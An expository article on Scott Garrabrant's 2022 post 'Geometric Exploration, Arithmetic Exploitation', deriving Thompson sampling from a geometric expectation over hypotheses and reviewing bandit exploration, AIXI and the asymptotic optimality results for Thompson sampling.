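# "Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation": Scott Garrabrant's argument about how agents should explore

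## Exploration before 2022: bandits, random trials and Thompson sampling

Scott Garrabrant, who writes on decision theory and rationality, published *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* on the web forum LessWrong in November 2022. It is the fourth of eight posts in his sequence *Geometric Rationality*. He argues that an agent unsure which world it is in should average rewards in the ordinary way within each hypothesis about the world, but combine the hypotheses by a kind of multiplication. The resulting rule is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, which Garrabrant claims explores just enough to learn.

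### The bandit problem

Statisticians and computer scientists usually study exploration through the multi-armed bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a machine with several arms, each with a fixed payout rate that she does not know. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest version, in which each arm pays either 1 or 0 and the gambler wants as many payouts as possible over a long run of pulls. She learns only about the arm she pulls, so each choice affects both what she earns and what she learns, and the best arm for earning may be a poor one for learning. Exploitation means taking the action that now looks best, while exploration means trying an action to find out what it does.

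The bandit problem came out of medicine, where the arms are treatments and each pull is a patient. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces it to a 1933 paper by Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, who saw no objection to acting on data "however meagre" before more came in. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that somebody suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Herbert Robbins, also a statistician, posed it again in 1952, apparently without knowing Thompson's work, and the name "bandit" dates from 1956.

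The obvious policy is the greedy one, which estimates each arm's payout rate from the results so far and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. But an arm's estimate changes only when the agent pulls that arm, so if an early estimate is too low, the agent may never correct it. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms that pay 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The agent starts out expecting 50% from each. Suppose it pulls the 70% arm twice and wins both times. That arm now has the highest estimate, so the agent keeps pulling it. The estimate settles near 70%, which is still above the 50% the agent expects from the two arms it hasn't tried, so it never learns that they pay more. In ten thousand simulated runs of a thousand pulls each, the greedy agent did not always end up on the best arm.

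Jacko reached a similar conclusion by exact calculation. He compared a range of policies on two-armed problems of up to 2,400 pulls, with the better arm always 20 percentage points ahead. The greedy policies had lower average results than almost every alternative, and their results varied more, because they fairly often committed too early to the worse arm. Splitting the pulls evenly had the lowest average of all because it never committed to either arm.

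Greedy policies fail when some arms are more informative than others, but they can be optimal when the arms are equally informative. Suppose the agent knows that one arm wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, but not which is which. A win on one arm is then exactly as informative as a loss on the other, so the agent gains nothing by choosing an arm for information, and the greedy policy is optimal. The 1956 paper that introduced the word "bandit" proved this for any two rates that add up to one.

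An agent can also solve the problem exactly by planning backward from the last pull, working out for each possible record of wins and losses which arm gives the best expected total from there on. This calculation includes the value of what each pull would reveal. Jacko's software does this for two arms and 4,440 pulls, but the computation grows very fast with the number of arms. John Gittins and a colleague found in 1974 that when there is no last pull and later rewards count for less, the agent can compute an index for each arm separately and pull the arm with the highest. Even this optimal agent eventually pulls one arm forever, and it may be the wrong one, because the agent stops testing once the discounted expected benefit of another test is less than the expected reward it would give up.

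### Epsilon-exploration

A simple remedy for the greedy agent's problem is to add some randomness. Under epsilon-exploration (usually called "epsilon-greedy" in textbooks), the agent takes a random action with a small probability epsilon, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With a fixed epsilon, the agent never stops trying every arm, so no arm can stay underrated forever.

Epsilon-exploration's weakness is that it spreads its random pulls evenly across all the arms. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has pulled arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, winning 600 and 400 times, and arm 3 only five times, winning twice. Arms 2 and 3 have the same observed success rate, but arm 2 has almost no chance of being the best, while arm 3 might be. Epsilon-exploration still tries both equally often at random, and it wastes more pulls when there are more arms. With a fixed epsilon,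 the agent also keeps losing reward to random pulls after it has nothing left to learn. It can shrink epsilon over time, but a schedule that suits one environment may be much too fast for another.

### Thompson's rule

Thompson's rule needs no epsilon. It does need a prior, meaning the probabilities that the agent gives to the different hypotheses at the start, where a hypothesis is a complete account of how the environment responds to actions. (In a bandit problem, that is a payout rate for every arm.) Updating the prior on what the agent has observed gives the posterior. The agent then repeats three steps:

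1. Draw one hypothesis at random from the posterior.
2. Take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Observe the result, update the posterior, and go back to step 1 with a fresh draw.

The agent draws payout rates, not payouts, and Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two. If it drew imaginary wins and losses, it would keep switching between a 90% arm and an 80% arm even after it knew both rates exactly. Because it draws rates, it stops switching as its uncertainty about them goes away.

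Under steps 1 and 2, the agent takes each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one, because it picks an action exactly when it has drawn a hypothesis that ranks that action first. This is why people also call the rule "probability matching". For the agent with the record of 600, 400 and 2 wins, the probabilities are about 82% for arm 1, nearly zero for arm 2 and 18% for arm 3, so its exploration goes almost entirely to arm 3, which could still be the best.

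In a smaller case that can be worked by hand, an agent has two arms, A and B, and starts from a uniform prior on each, so every payout rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It has pulled A once and won, and has never pulled B. After *s* wins and *f* losses, an arm's expected payout rate is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2), which is 2/3 for A and 1/2 for B.

A greedy agent pulls A and keeps pulling it as long as A's wins outnumber its losses. If A pays 70% of the time, the chance that its losses ever catch up with its wins is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. So the agent has a 4/7 chance of never trying B, even if B would pay every time.

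With epsilon at 10%, the agent pulls at random one time in ten, and half of those pulls land on B, so it tries B 5% of the time.

For Thompson sampling, what matters is the probability that B's rate is higher than A's. After one win, the posterior density of A's rate *a* is 2*a*: the flat prior times the probability *a* of the win, scaled up so that the total is one. B's rate is still uniform, so it exceeds any given *a* with probability 1 − *a*. Putting the two together:

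P(B is better than A) = ∫₀¹ 2*a*(1 − *a*) d*a* = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

So the agent tries B one third of the time, nearly seven times as often as the epsilon-explorer. This lowers the expected payout of its next pull to 0.611, compared with 0.667 for the greedy agent and 0.658 for the epsilon-explorer. Any argument for Thompson sampling therefore has to depend on the payouts of later pulls.

Those pulls look different because the one-third chance of trying B changes with the evidence. If the agent tries B and loses, the probability that B is better drops to 1/6. If B wins, the two records are equal and the probability rises to 1/2. If the agent keeps choosing A and A keeps winning, the chance of trying B after *n* straight wins is 1/(*n* + 2). That chance falls to 5%, the epsilon-explorer's fixed rate, after eighteen wins and to 1% after ninety-eight.

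Russo and colleagues report that academics largely ignored Thompson sampling for decades, until two influential papers showed how well it performed in practice. A few researchers had rediscovered it independently in the meantime. Companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it for problems such as choosing which advertisement to show.

### Arithmetic and geometric expectation

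None of the usual accounts of Thompson sampling mention multiplication. Garrabrant's restatement depends on it, through a less familiar kind of average.

The ordinary average, or arithmetic expectation, weights each value by its probability and adds. If a quantity takes the values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

E = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + …

The geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies:

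G = *x*₁^*p*₁ × *x*₂^*p*₂ × …

If the values 1 and 9 are equally likely, E is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and G is the square root of 1 × 9, which is 3. For values that are never negative, G is at most E, and the two are equal only when there is no spread. G is also very sensitive to low values. If the 1 is replaced with a 0, E falls from 5 to 4.5, while G falls from 3 to 0. Any positive probability of a zero makes G equal 0.

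The geometric expectation is an old acquaintance in disguise. Take the logarithm of G, and the powers turn into weights and the product into a sum:

ln G = *p*₁ ln *x*₁ + *p*₂ ln *x*₂ + …

The right-hand side is the expected logarithm. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, maximizing G is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm. For example, the even gamble on 1 or 9 has a higher E than a sure 4 (5 versus 4), but it has a lower G (3 versus 4) and a lower expected logarithm (1.10 versus 1.39).

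In his sequence, Garrabrant finds this pattern in Kelly betting (staking wealth to maximize its expected logarithm), Nash bargaining (choosing the policy that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over a fallback outcome) and log scoring (grading a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened). Thompson sampling is the least obvious example on his list, since Thompson's original rule contains neither a product nor a logarithm.

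### AIXI

In a bandit problem, a bad pull loses one payout and leaves the machine unchanged. In general environments, an action can change everything that follows, and exploring may lead "into traps from which the agent cannot recover" (Leike, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). The standard ideal of an agent for such environments is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones, updates it by Bayes' rule, and picks the actions with the highest expected total of discounted future reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as a theoretical benchmark, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still calls it a gold standard for a single learning agent.

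Unlike the greedy gambler, AIXI plans ahead and values information by its expected benefit. Hutter conjectured that this would eventually make it act optimally, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, reports that Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 for every Bayesian agent of this kind with a fixed prior. These agents fail for the same reason as the optimal bandit planner. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that at some point the agent judges its current policy good enough and the expected payoff of exploring further too small to justify it.

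How badly this can go depends on the prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter attribute this to discounting, which makes the agent start exploiting before it has had time to explore, so it relies heavily on its initial beliefs. To show the effect, they constructed a "dogmatic prior" that gives high probability to environments where any departure from a particular policy brings zero reward forever. As long as that policy yields reasonably high reward, AIXI follows it, even if a far better one is available, and so never makes the observation that would show the prior's prediction to be false.

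## The November 2022 post: three rules for choosing an action

Garrabrant describes *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* as mostly "propaganda for Thompson sampling". He sets up a small model of an agent learning about its environment, writes down the most obvious rule for choosing an action, and then changes that rule twice. After the second change, the rule is Thompson sampling.

### The toy model

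Each day the agent picks an action *a* from a fixed set, and the environment responds with an observation *e*. Either may randomize and react to everything that has happened so far. A function *r*, which the agent knows, turns each observation into a reward. Daily rewards are bounded above and below.

The agent does not know the environment, so it has a prior over hypotheses. A hypothesis *h* takes the history so far and today's action and returns a probability for each possible observation. This means a single hypothesis can be probabilistic, such as "this arm gives a reward 70% of the time". If the agent is unsure whether the rate is 70% or 30%, it is uncertain between two hypotheses. Each day the agent updates its prior to a posterior and tries to do well on that day's reward alone.

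Garrabrant points out two assumptions: that the agent knows what it is trying to optimize, and that it gets high-quality feedback on how well it is doing. He calls the second "a substantial philosophical assumption", because it amounts to saying that the agent has no preferences over the entire future. Everything it cares about has to show up in its observations. Someone who wants her grandchildren to flourish after her death doesn't fit the model, because she will get no feedback on whether they do.

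Garrabrant considers looking only one day ahead mostly a simplification. But it means that none of his three rules gives an action credit for what the agent would learn from it, so any exploration is a by-product of the rule.

### The three formulas

Each rule chooses a distribution *p*, which gives the probability that the agent takes each action. In the formulas, "argmax" means the choice that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The hypothesis *h* is drawn from the posterior, the action *a* from *p*, and the observation *e* from what *h* predicts after *a*.

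**Expected-reward rule:** *p* = argmaxₚ Eₕ Eₐ Eₑ *r*(*e*)

Under this rule, the agent chooses so that its average reward, over everything it is unsure about, is as high as possible. Garrabrant calls the rule "AIXI", a label that one commenter disliked because the "XI" can stand for Hutter's universal prior, which the toy model doesn't require. The rule also lacks AIXI's planning, which makes it closer to the greedy gambler in a bandit problem.

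An agent that follows this rule never needs to randomize. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a 2025 exposition of Garrabrant's sequence, explains that the expected value of a mixture of actions is a weighted average of their values, so at least one action in the mixture is as good as the mixture itself.

The other two rules use *m*(*h*), the action with the highest average reward if *h* is true.

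**Plurality rule:** *p* = argmaxₚ Eₕ Pₐ(*a* = *m*(*h*))

This rule maximizes the probability that a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior ranks the agent's action first. Garrabrant compares this to a vote in which each hypothesis backs its top action. Again the agent has no reason to randomize, so it takes the action that the largest share of the posterior ranks first.

**Thompson sampling:** *p* = argmaxₚ Gₕ Pₐ(*a* = *m*(*h*))

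The only change from the plurality rule is that G replaces E. The rule chooses *p* to maximize a product with one factor for each hypothesis. Each factor is the probability that the agent takes the action the hypothesis ranks first, raised to the power of the hypothesis's posterior probability.

Two changes therefore turn the expected-reward rule into Thompson sampling. The first replaces the size of an action's reward with whether the action ranks first, and the second replaces a sum with a product. Garrabrant said in a reply to a commenter that the two changes don't have to be made together. Making only the second gives something like Nash bargaining between hypotheses.

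### A worked example

Suppose the agent has three hypotheses and three actions, with these average rewards:

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Average over hypotheses | | 3 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

Under the expected-reward rule, the agent takes y, which gives a reward of at least 5 whichever hypothesis is true. Under the plurality rule, it takes x, because x has a 50% posterior probability of being the best action, even though it gives no reward otherwise. Under Thompson sampling, it takes x, y and z with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, for an average reward of 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 5.3 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 3.33. On a single day, both alternatives therefore give a much lower average reward than the expected-reward rule.

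If the reward for z under hypothesis 3 rises from 6 to 1,000, the average for z rises to 200, and the expected-reward agent switches from y to z. Any reward above 26.5 would have been enough. The other two rules give the same choices as before, because z already had the highest reward under hypothesis 3 and that hypothesis still has a probability of 0.2.

This is what Garrabrant means by saying the plurality rule has some resistance to Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Under the plurality rule, a larger promise doesn't help him, since a hypothesis counts only in proportion to its probability. Under Thompson sampling, if handing over the wallet is best only under a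 one-in-a-million hypothesis, you do it about one time in a million.

This resistance also makes the agent ignore large stakes even when they are real. If the posterior in the altered example is well calibrated, z yields 200 a day on average, but the agent with the plurality rule keeps taking x for a reward of 3. The toy model rules out the most extreme muggings because its rewards are bounded. The stranger cannot credibly promise more than the maximum, so a sufficiently improbable promise would not sway the expected-reward agent either.

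Both alternatives also depend on how the agent divides its beliefs into hypotheses. Suppose it merges hypotheses 1 and 3 into one hypothesis with probability 0.7, under which the rewards follow the first pattern with probability 5/7 and the third with probability 2/7. The average rewards under the merged hypothesis are about 4.3 for x, 5 for y and 1.7 for z, so y ranks first, as it does under hypothesis 2. The agent now always takes y under either alternative, although its beliefs about today's rewards have not changed. The expected-reward rule chooses y with or without the merger. Garrabrant notes this difference and says that uncertainty within a hypothesis in effect forms a voting bloc.

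### Why the product leads to probability matching

Let *q*(*a*) be the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that rank action *a* first, which is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the original example. The logarithm of the quantity that Thompson sampling maximizes is then

ln G = Σ *q*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*)

The claim is that this is largest when *p* = *q*. To prove it, compare any *p* with *q*, summing over the actions for which *q*(*a*) is above zero:

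Σ *q* ln *p* − Σ *q* ln *q* = Σ *q* ln(*p*/*q*) ≤ Σ *q*(*p*/*q* − 1) = Σ *p* − Σ *q* ≤ 0

The first inequality holds because ln *u* is never more than *u* − 1, and the two are equal only when *u* is 1. The second holds because the *q*'s add up to one and the *p*'s to at most one. So no distribution beats *p* = *q*, and no other distribution ties with it. (Garrabrant leaves aside hypotheses that rank two actions equally first.)

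If the agent moves a small amount of probability from x to y, the plurality rule's score always changes at the rate *q*(y) − *q*(x). This is negative here, so the agent should instead move probability from y to x until x has all of it. Under the product, ln G changes at the rate *q*(y)/*p*(y) − *q*(x)/*p*(x). The less probability y has, the more ln G rises when y gets a little more, and the gain disappears only when the two ratios are equal.

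In the example, the 50/30/20 mixture gives G = 0.5^0.5 × 0.3^0.3 × 0.2^0.2 ≈ 0.357. An even split gives 0.333, and 98/1/1 gives 0.099. Putting all the weight on x gives zero, because hypotheses 2 and 3 then contribute factors of 0^0.3 and 0^0.2.

The same algebra explains why log scoring rewards honest forecasters. Garrabrant discusses log scoring in *The Geometric Expectation*, the preceding post in the sequence. A Thompson sampling agent forecasts which action is best, then chooses an action by sampling from that forecast.

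But other scoring rules also reward honesty, which weakens the case for the product in particular. Suppose the agent pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between *p* and the distribution that puts all its probability on *m*(*h*), and minimizes the arithmetic average of that penalty over hypotheses. The best *p* is again 50/30/20. So an agent can arrive at probability matching through either the geometric expectation or an arithmetic average.

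More broadly, Garrabrant likes the product because it gives proportional representation. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, an earlier post in the sequence, illustrates this with bets on a coin. A bettor with 200 dollars who thinks tails is 65% likely puts 130 dollars on tails and 70 on heads, a net bet of 60 on tails. Two people with the same combined wealth and the same average belief, weighted by wealth, make the same net bet between them. If everyone instead puts all their money on the side they think is more likely, the first bettor has 200 dollars on tails, while the bets of the other two, who lean opposite ways, cancel out.

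The same thing can happen with actions. If two nearly identical versions of x replace it, and half of hypothesis 1's probability favours each, the shares become 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, so an agent using the plurality rule switches to y. An agent using Thompson sampling still takes one of the two versions of x half the time.

### Ortega and Braun's earlier derivation

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had already derived the same rule from an expected logarithm. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2010), they consider an engineer who has designed a suitable controller for each environment her machine might face, but doesn't know which one it will face. They ask how she can build a single controller that behaves as much as possible like the right one.

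They measure closeness by relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode draws from one distribution using a code designed for another. If the controller for environment *h* takes action *a* with probability P(*a*|*h*), and the new controller takes it with probability *p*(*a*), the relative entropy is

*D*ₕ = Σₐ P(*a*|*h*) log [P(*a*|*h*) / *p*(*a*)]

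Ortega and Braun compute such a term for each action and each observation, add the terms up over time, and average the totals over environments, weighted by their prior probabilities. The controller that minimizes this average uses ordinary Bayesian prediction for observations. It chooses actions by what they call the Bayesian control rule, which is to draw an environment from the posterior and do what the controller for that environment would do.

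For the derivation to work, the agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose the agent in the example has just taken x. Only the controller for hypothesis 1 would take x, so if the agent updated on its own choice, it would become certain of hypothesis 1 before it saw any reward. Ortega and Braun avoid this by treating past actions as interventions, meaning events that the agent itself set, and updating only on the environment's response.

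Garrabrant's post does not mention their paper, and the comparison between the two criteria appears in neither work, but it takes only two lines. In Ortega and Braun's bandit example, each controller always pulls the lever with the highest payout rate. So P(*a*|*h*) is 1 for *m*(*h*) and 0 for everything else, and after any given history the part of their criterion that concerns the next action becomes

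Eₕ *D*ₕ = Eₕ log [1 / *p*(*m*(*h*))] = −Eₕ log *p*(*m*(*h*))

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing Eₕ log *p*(*m*(*h*)), and therefore the same as maximizing Gₕ *p*(*m*(*h*)), which is Garrabrant's formula.

The order of the two distributions in a relative entropy matters. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) explains that when the true probabilities of being optimal come first, as they do here, a policy incurs an infinite penalty if it never takes an action that might be optimal. With the order reversed, it can drop such an action and incur only a finite penalty. If the agent in the example has to settle on one action, the reversed penalties are about 0.69 for x, 1.20 for y and 1.61 for z, so it would pick x, as it would under the plurality rule.

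In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) equate their rule with Thompson's and compare it with expected-utility maximization. An expected-utility maximizer averages over its beliefs before it picks an action, while a Thompson sampler acts on a single draw from them. Ortega and Braun argue that acting on a draw is principled when the agent cannot work out the optimal policy in advance because the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

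They do not claim that it matches the optimal policy. In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward only after *k* consecutive uses of action A, or else only after *k* consecutive uses of B, and it doesn't know which. Any wrong action sends it back to the start. An optimal planner finds out which action is rewarded in *k* steps. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step picks A or B with equal probability until it happens to get a long enough run, which takes about 2^*k* steps, or roughly a million when *k* is 20. Ortega and Braun suggest keeping the same draw for several steps, but add that this can also fail if the environment keeps changing.

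Thompson sampling and its link to an expected logarithm were already known by 2022. Garrabrant reframed Thompson sampling by writing it as the plurality rule with one symbol changed and putting it in the same family as Nash bargaining and Kelly betting.

Researchers are still proposing other accounts of what the rule optimizes. In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) call it a heuristic that Thompson introduced without an explicit objective. For two arms, they show that its expected next payout *x* minimizes (*M* − *x*)² + *νx*, where *M* is the expected payout rate of whichever arm is better and *ν* measures the remaining uncertainty about which arm that is. In the earlier case of an arm with one win and an untried arm, *M* is 0.75 and *ν* is about 0.278, so *x* is about 0.611, the figure that probability matching gives.

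Unlike Garrabrant's formula, this one depends on how much better one arm might be, but both describe the same behaviour. Qu and colleagues also used their formula to look for improvements, keeping the squared term but replacing *ν* with a quantity derived by planning ahead. In their simulations, the resulting policy lost substantially less reward than Thompson sampling.

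## Does Thompson sampling explore just enough? The argument and the theorems

Thompson sampling can earn much less than the expected-reward rule on a single day, so Garrabrant argues for it based on what the agent learns. He claims that if the true hypothesis starts with any positive probability, the agent's chance of taking the truly best action converges to 1. Neither the expected-reward rule nor the plurality rule has this property.

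### The wolves hypothesis

Garrabrant's example is a hypothesis that is almost entirely true, but wrongly predicts that wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. Suppose the agent chooses between *a* and *b* every day. Action *b* always gives a reward of 0.5. Action *a* actually gives a reward of 1, but the agent assigns 90% probability to the hypothesis that wolves will come and *a* will give 0. For now, assume the agent would lose only that day's reward if the wolves came.

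Under the expected-reward rule, *a* is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and *b* is worth 0.5, so the agent takes *b*. Under the plurality rule it also takes *b*, which is the better action with 90% posterior probability. Since *b* gives the same reward under both hypotheses, the agent learns nothing from taking it, and its belief in the wolves never changes.

With epsilon at 10%, half of the random actions are *a*, so the agent first tries *a* after 20 days on average. It then knows that there are no wolves, but it still takes *b* on 5% of days, so it permanently loses an average of 0.025 a day. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved a similar result for a very wide class of environments. Their agent predicts its own future reward for each action, takes the action with the highest prediction, and acts at random at a fixed rate. If the correct predictor is among its candidates, suitable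 settings bring the agent arbitrarily close to the best possible value, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it gets all the way there.

Under Thompson sampling, the agent takes *a* with probability 0.1 each day until it first does so. That one try refutes the wolves hypothesis, and from then on the agent always takes *a*. On average, the first try comes on day ten, so the agent spends nine days on *b* and loses 4.5 in total.

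### Exploring on a schedule

An agent could also shrink epsilon over time, for instance to 1/*t* on day *t*. It would then explore infinitely often, but on a share of days that tends to zero, which is called density-zero exploration. Garrabrant shows that this isn't enough. Suppose that under the false hypothesis the wolves come only on days 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent explores on those days with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the chance that it never explores on any of them is

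(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.29

Half of its random actions are *b*, so the chance that it never takes *a* on any of those days is about 0.58. In that case it keeps avoiding imaginary wolves on every day whose number is a power of two.

If epsilon decays more slowly, the agent can still miss rarer events, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. With epsilon at 1/√*t*, for example, the agent has the same 29% chance of never exploring on days 4, 16, 64 and so on.

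Every preset density-zero schedule has this weakness. If the share of exploring days tends to zero, epsilon must get arbitrarily small on some days. We can therefore choose a day with epsilon below 1/200, a later one below 1/400, then one below 1/800, and so on. These probabilities add up to less than 1/100, so the agent has more than a 99% chance of never exploring on any of the chosen days. It will probably never rule out a hypothesis that puts the wolves on exactly those days.

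How much this matters depends on whether every day counts equally. An agent that is wrong only on powers of two makes ten mistakes in the first 1,024 days, and its average loss per day goes to zero. Garrabrant replies that those days may be the only ones that really matter.

A Thompson sampling agent doesn't explore on a schedule. On ordinary days both hypotheses rank *a* first, so it takes *a* without exploring. On days that are powers of two the hypotheses disagree, and it tries *a* with probability 0.1, no matter how late the day is. It therefore takes ten such days on average to try *a*, and the tenth is day 1,024. Its exploration has density zero too, but it happens on days when there is something to learn.

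### Garrabrant's proof sketch

Garrabrant briefly sketches why this works in general, assuming that the best action is always better than every other action by at least some fixed margin. Whenever the agent takes a wrong action, he argues, each hypothesis that ranks that action above the best one loses probability on average, relative to the true hypothesis. The margin puts a lower limit on this loss. So any hypothesis that disagrees infinitely often with the true one about which action is best ends up with zero probability relative to it.

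This isn't literally true in the wolves example. Taking *b* is a mistake, and the wolves hypothesis ranks *b* first, but it also predicts *b*'s reward correctly, so it loses no probability when the agent takes *b*. The agent refutes the hypothesis by taking *a*, the right action.

The argument can be repaired. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, *a*'s average reward is 0.2 higher than *b*'s, and a false hypothesis ranks *b* first. That hypothesis must be wrong by at least 0.1 about the average reward of *a* or of *b*. The agent takes *b* at least as often as it draws the false hypothesis, and *a* at least as often as it draws the true one. As long as both hypotheses keep some probability, the agent will keep taking the action whose average reward the false hypothesis gets wrong. Each time it does, the logarithm of the false hypothesis's odds against the true one falls by at least 2 × 0.1²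 = 0.02 on average. Meanwhile, the chance that the true hypothesis's posterior ever drops to a tenth of its prior is at most 10%.

The fixed margin is a restrictive assumption. If the best action's lead on day *t* is only 1/*t* and rewards are noisy, the agent may never collect enough evidence to tell which action is best. But the reward lost each day by choosing wrongly also shrinks to zero, which suggests measuring success by lost reward instead of by the chance of picking the best action.

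Even with a fixed margin, the agent may never stop making mistakes. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent assigns 50% probability to this day never coming and spreads the rest over all possible days, with less for later ones. Suppose the day never comes. After trying the second action on day 100 and getting nothing, the agent assigns a total probability of 1/103 to the remaining dates. If it maximizes expected reward with a discount factor of 0.9, it never tries that action again, because another try is worth at most about 0.455 and the safe action is worth 0.5.

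Right after the failed test, a Thompson sampler's daily chance of testing again is close to zero. That chance climbs back toward 1/103 as more of the possible dates pass, and there is an even chance of another test by about day 270. Later tests become increasingly rare but never stop.

### The 2016 theorems

Six years before Garrabrant's post, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gave a full proof of a related result. Its agent starts with a countable list of possible environments, which must include the true one. An environment can be random, hide its state and depend on the whole history, and it may never return to an earlier situation.

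Unlike Garrabrant's agent, theirs cares about future rewards, with a discount. After each draw, it follows the best policy for the drawn environment for a whole planning horizon, which is enough steps to cover nearly all of the discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.99, covering 99% takes 459 steps. This lets the agent complete experiments that need many identical actions in a row, like the one in Ortega and Braun's example.

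Leike and colleagues compare the agent's value (its expected discounted reward from now on) with that of the best policy from the same point. They prove that the expected shortfall converges to zero. Equivalently, for any given amount, the probability that the shortfall exceeds it goes to zero. They need no fixed margin but give no rate of convergence.

In his thesis, Leike explains the idea by sorting the environments that the agent might draw into three groups:

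- For some, the best policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment. Drawing one of these does no harm.
- Others promise more reward than the agent can really get. When the agent follows their policies, it is disappointed and lowers their probability.
- The rest promise too little, as the wolves hypothesis does. The agent may learn nothing by following their policies, but it sees that they are wrong when it draws an environment from the first group and does better than they predicted.

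In random environments bad luck can look like a refutation, so the actual proof takes another route. A Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate over time. If an environment *ρ* keeps a lasting share of the posterior, the agent keeps drawing it, so following *ρ*'s best policy is part of the agent's own behaviour. The same goes for the true environment. Eventually, then, *ρ* and the true environment must give nearly the same predictions for both policies, which leads to

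best value in truth ≈ value in *ρ* of the truly best policy ≤ best value in *ρ* ≈ value in truth of *ρ*'s best policy

So the policy that the agent follows after drawing *ρ* is nearly as good as the best one.

The theorem does not guarantee that the shortfall goes to zero with probability 1, and Leike and colleagues give a counterexample. One action always pays 1/2, and the other starts a detour that pays nothing. Under each rival hypothesis, from some step onward, taking the detour action twice in a row leads to a better reward. The agent can never refute the rivals whose step is still to come, so it takes the detour infinitely often. Once it has started, it would do best to turn back, but it has committed to its hypothesis for a whole horizon and goes on. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below the best. This shortfall keeps recurring, though more and more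 rarely. Garrabrant's agent avoids this problem because it draws a new hypothesis every day.

Leike and colleagues also show that the agent's average regret per step goes to zero if the environment is recoverable. Regret is the total reward the agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for *t* steps and then switches to the best policy can expect almost as much future value as one that followed the best policy throughout, with the difference going to zero as *t* grows. The result also requires the discounting horizon to grow more slowly than time.

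No agent can have such a guarantee without recoverability. In an example in Leike's thesis, an agent must choose between two buttons. One leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whichever it presses first, there is an environment in which it loses one unit of reward on every later step.

### What later work settled

Leike and colleagues left open whether any agent could reach the best value with probability 1 in all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, built one that can, provided its horizon stays bounded. Their agent, Inq, plans "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to follow one the more it expects to learn from it. Its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its chance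 of exploring goes to zero. Like Thompson sampling, Inq explores in response to its own uncertainty and needs no fixed schedule.

A second question was whether Thompson sampling's average shortfall over its lifetime goes to zero with probability 1, a property called weak asymptotic optimality. The 2016 paper proves only convergence in expectation and explicitly leaves this question open, though Cohen, Catt and Hutter cite it in both their 2019 and 2020 papers when they state that Thompson sampling has the property. The difference is small, since convergence in expectation already means a large average shortfall becomes less and less likely.

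There has been more progress on rates. Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, study an agent that draws one of finitely many candidate models at every step. They show that its expected shortfall goes to zero exponentially fast and that, under mild further conditions, the shortfall itself goes to zero with probability 1. However, they assume the agent can get from any part of the environment to any other, which rules out traps.

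Thompson sampling can also take far too long to succeed. In *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions*, Zhang and Combes (2021) prove that when each choice combines many components, Thompson sampling's regret can grow exponentially with the number of components, so it can do worse than random choice over any practical period.

### Traps

Suppose the wolves are real and fatal, so taking *a* means no reward ever again. The same agent, which assigns 90% probability to the wolves, still takes *a* with probability 0.1 on the first day. If it survives by taking *b*, it has learned nothing, so it runs the same risk the next day. It has a 52% chance of dying within a week and 99% within 44 days. A stronger belief in the wolves would only delay its death.

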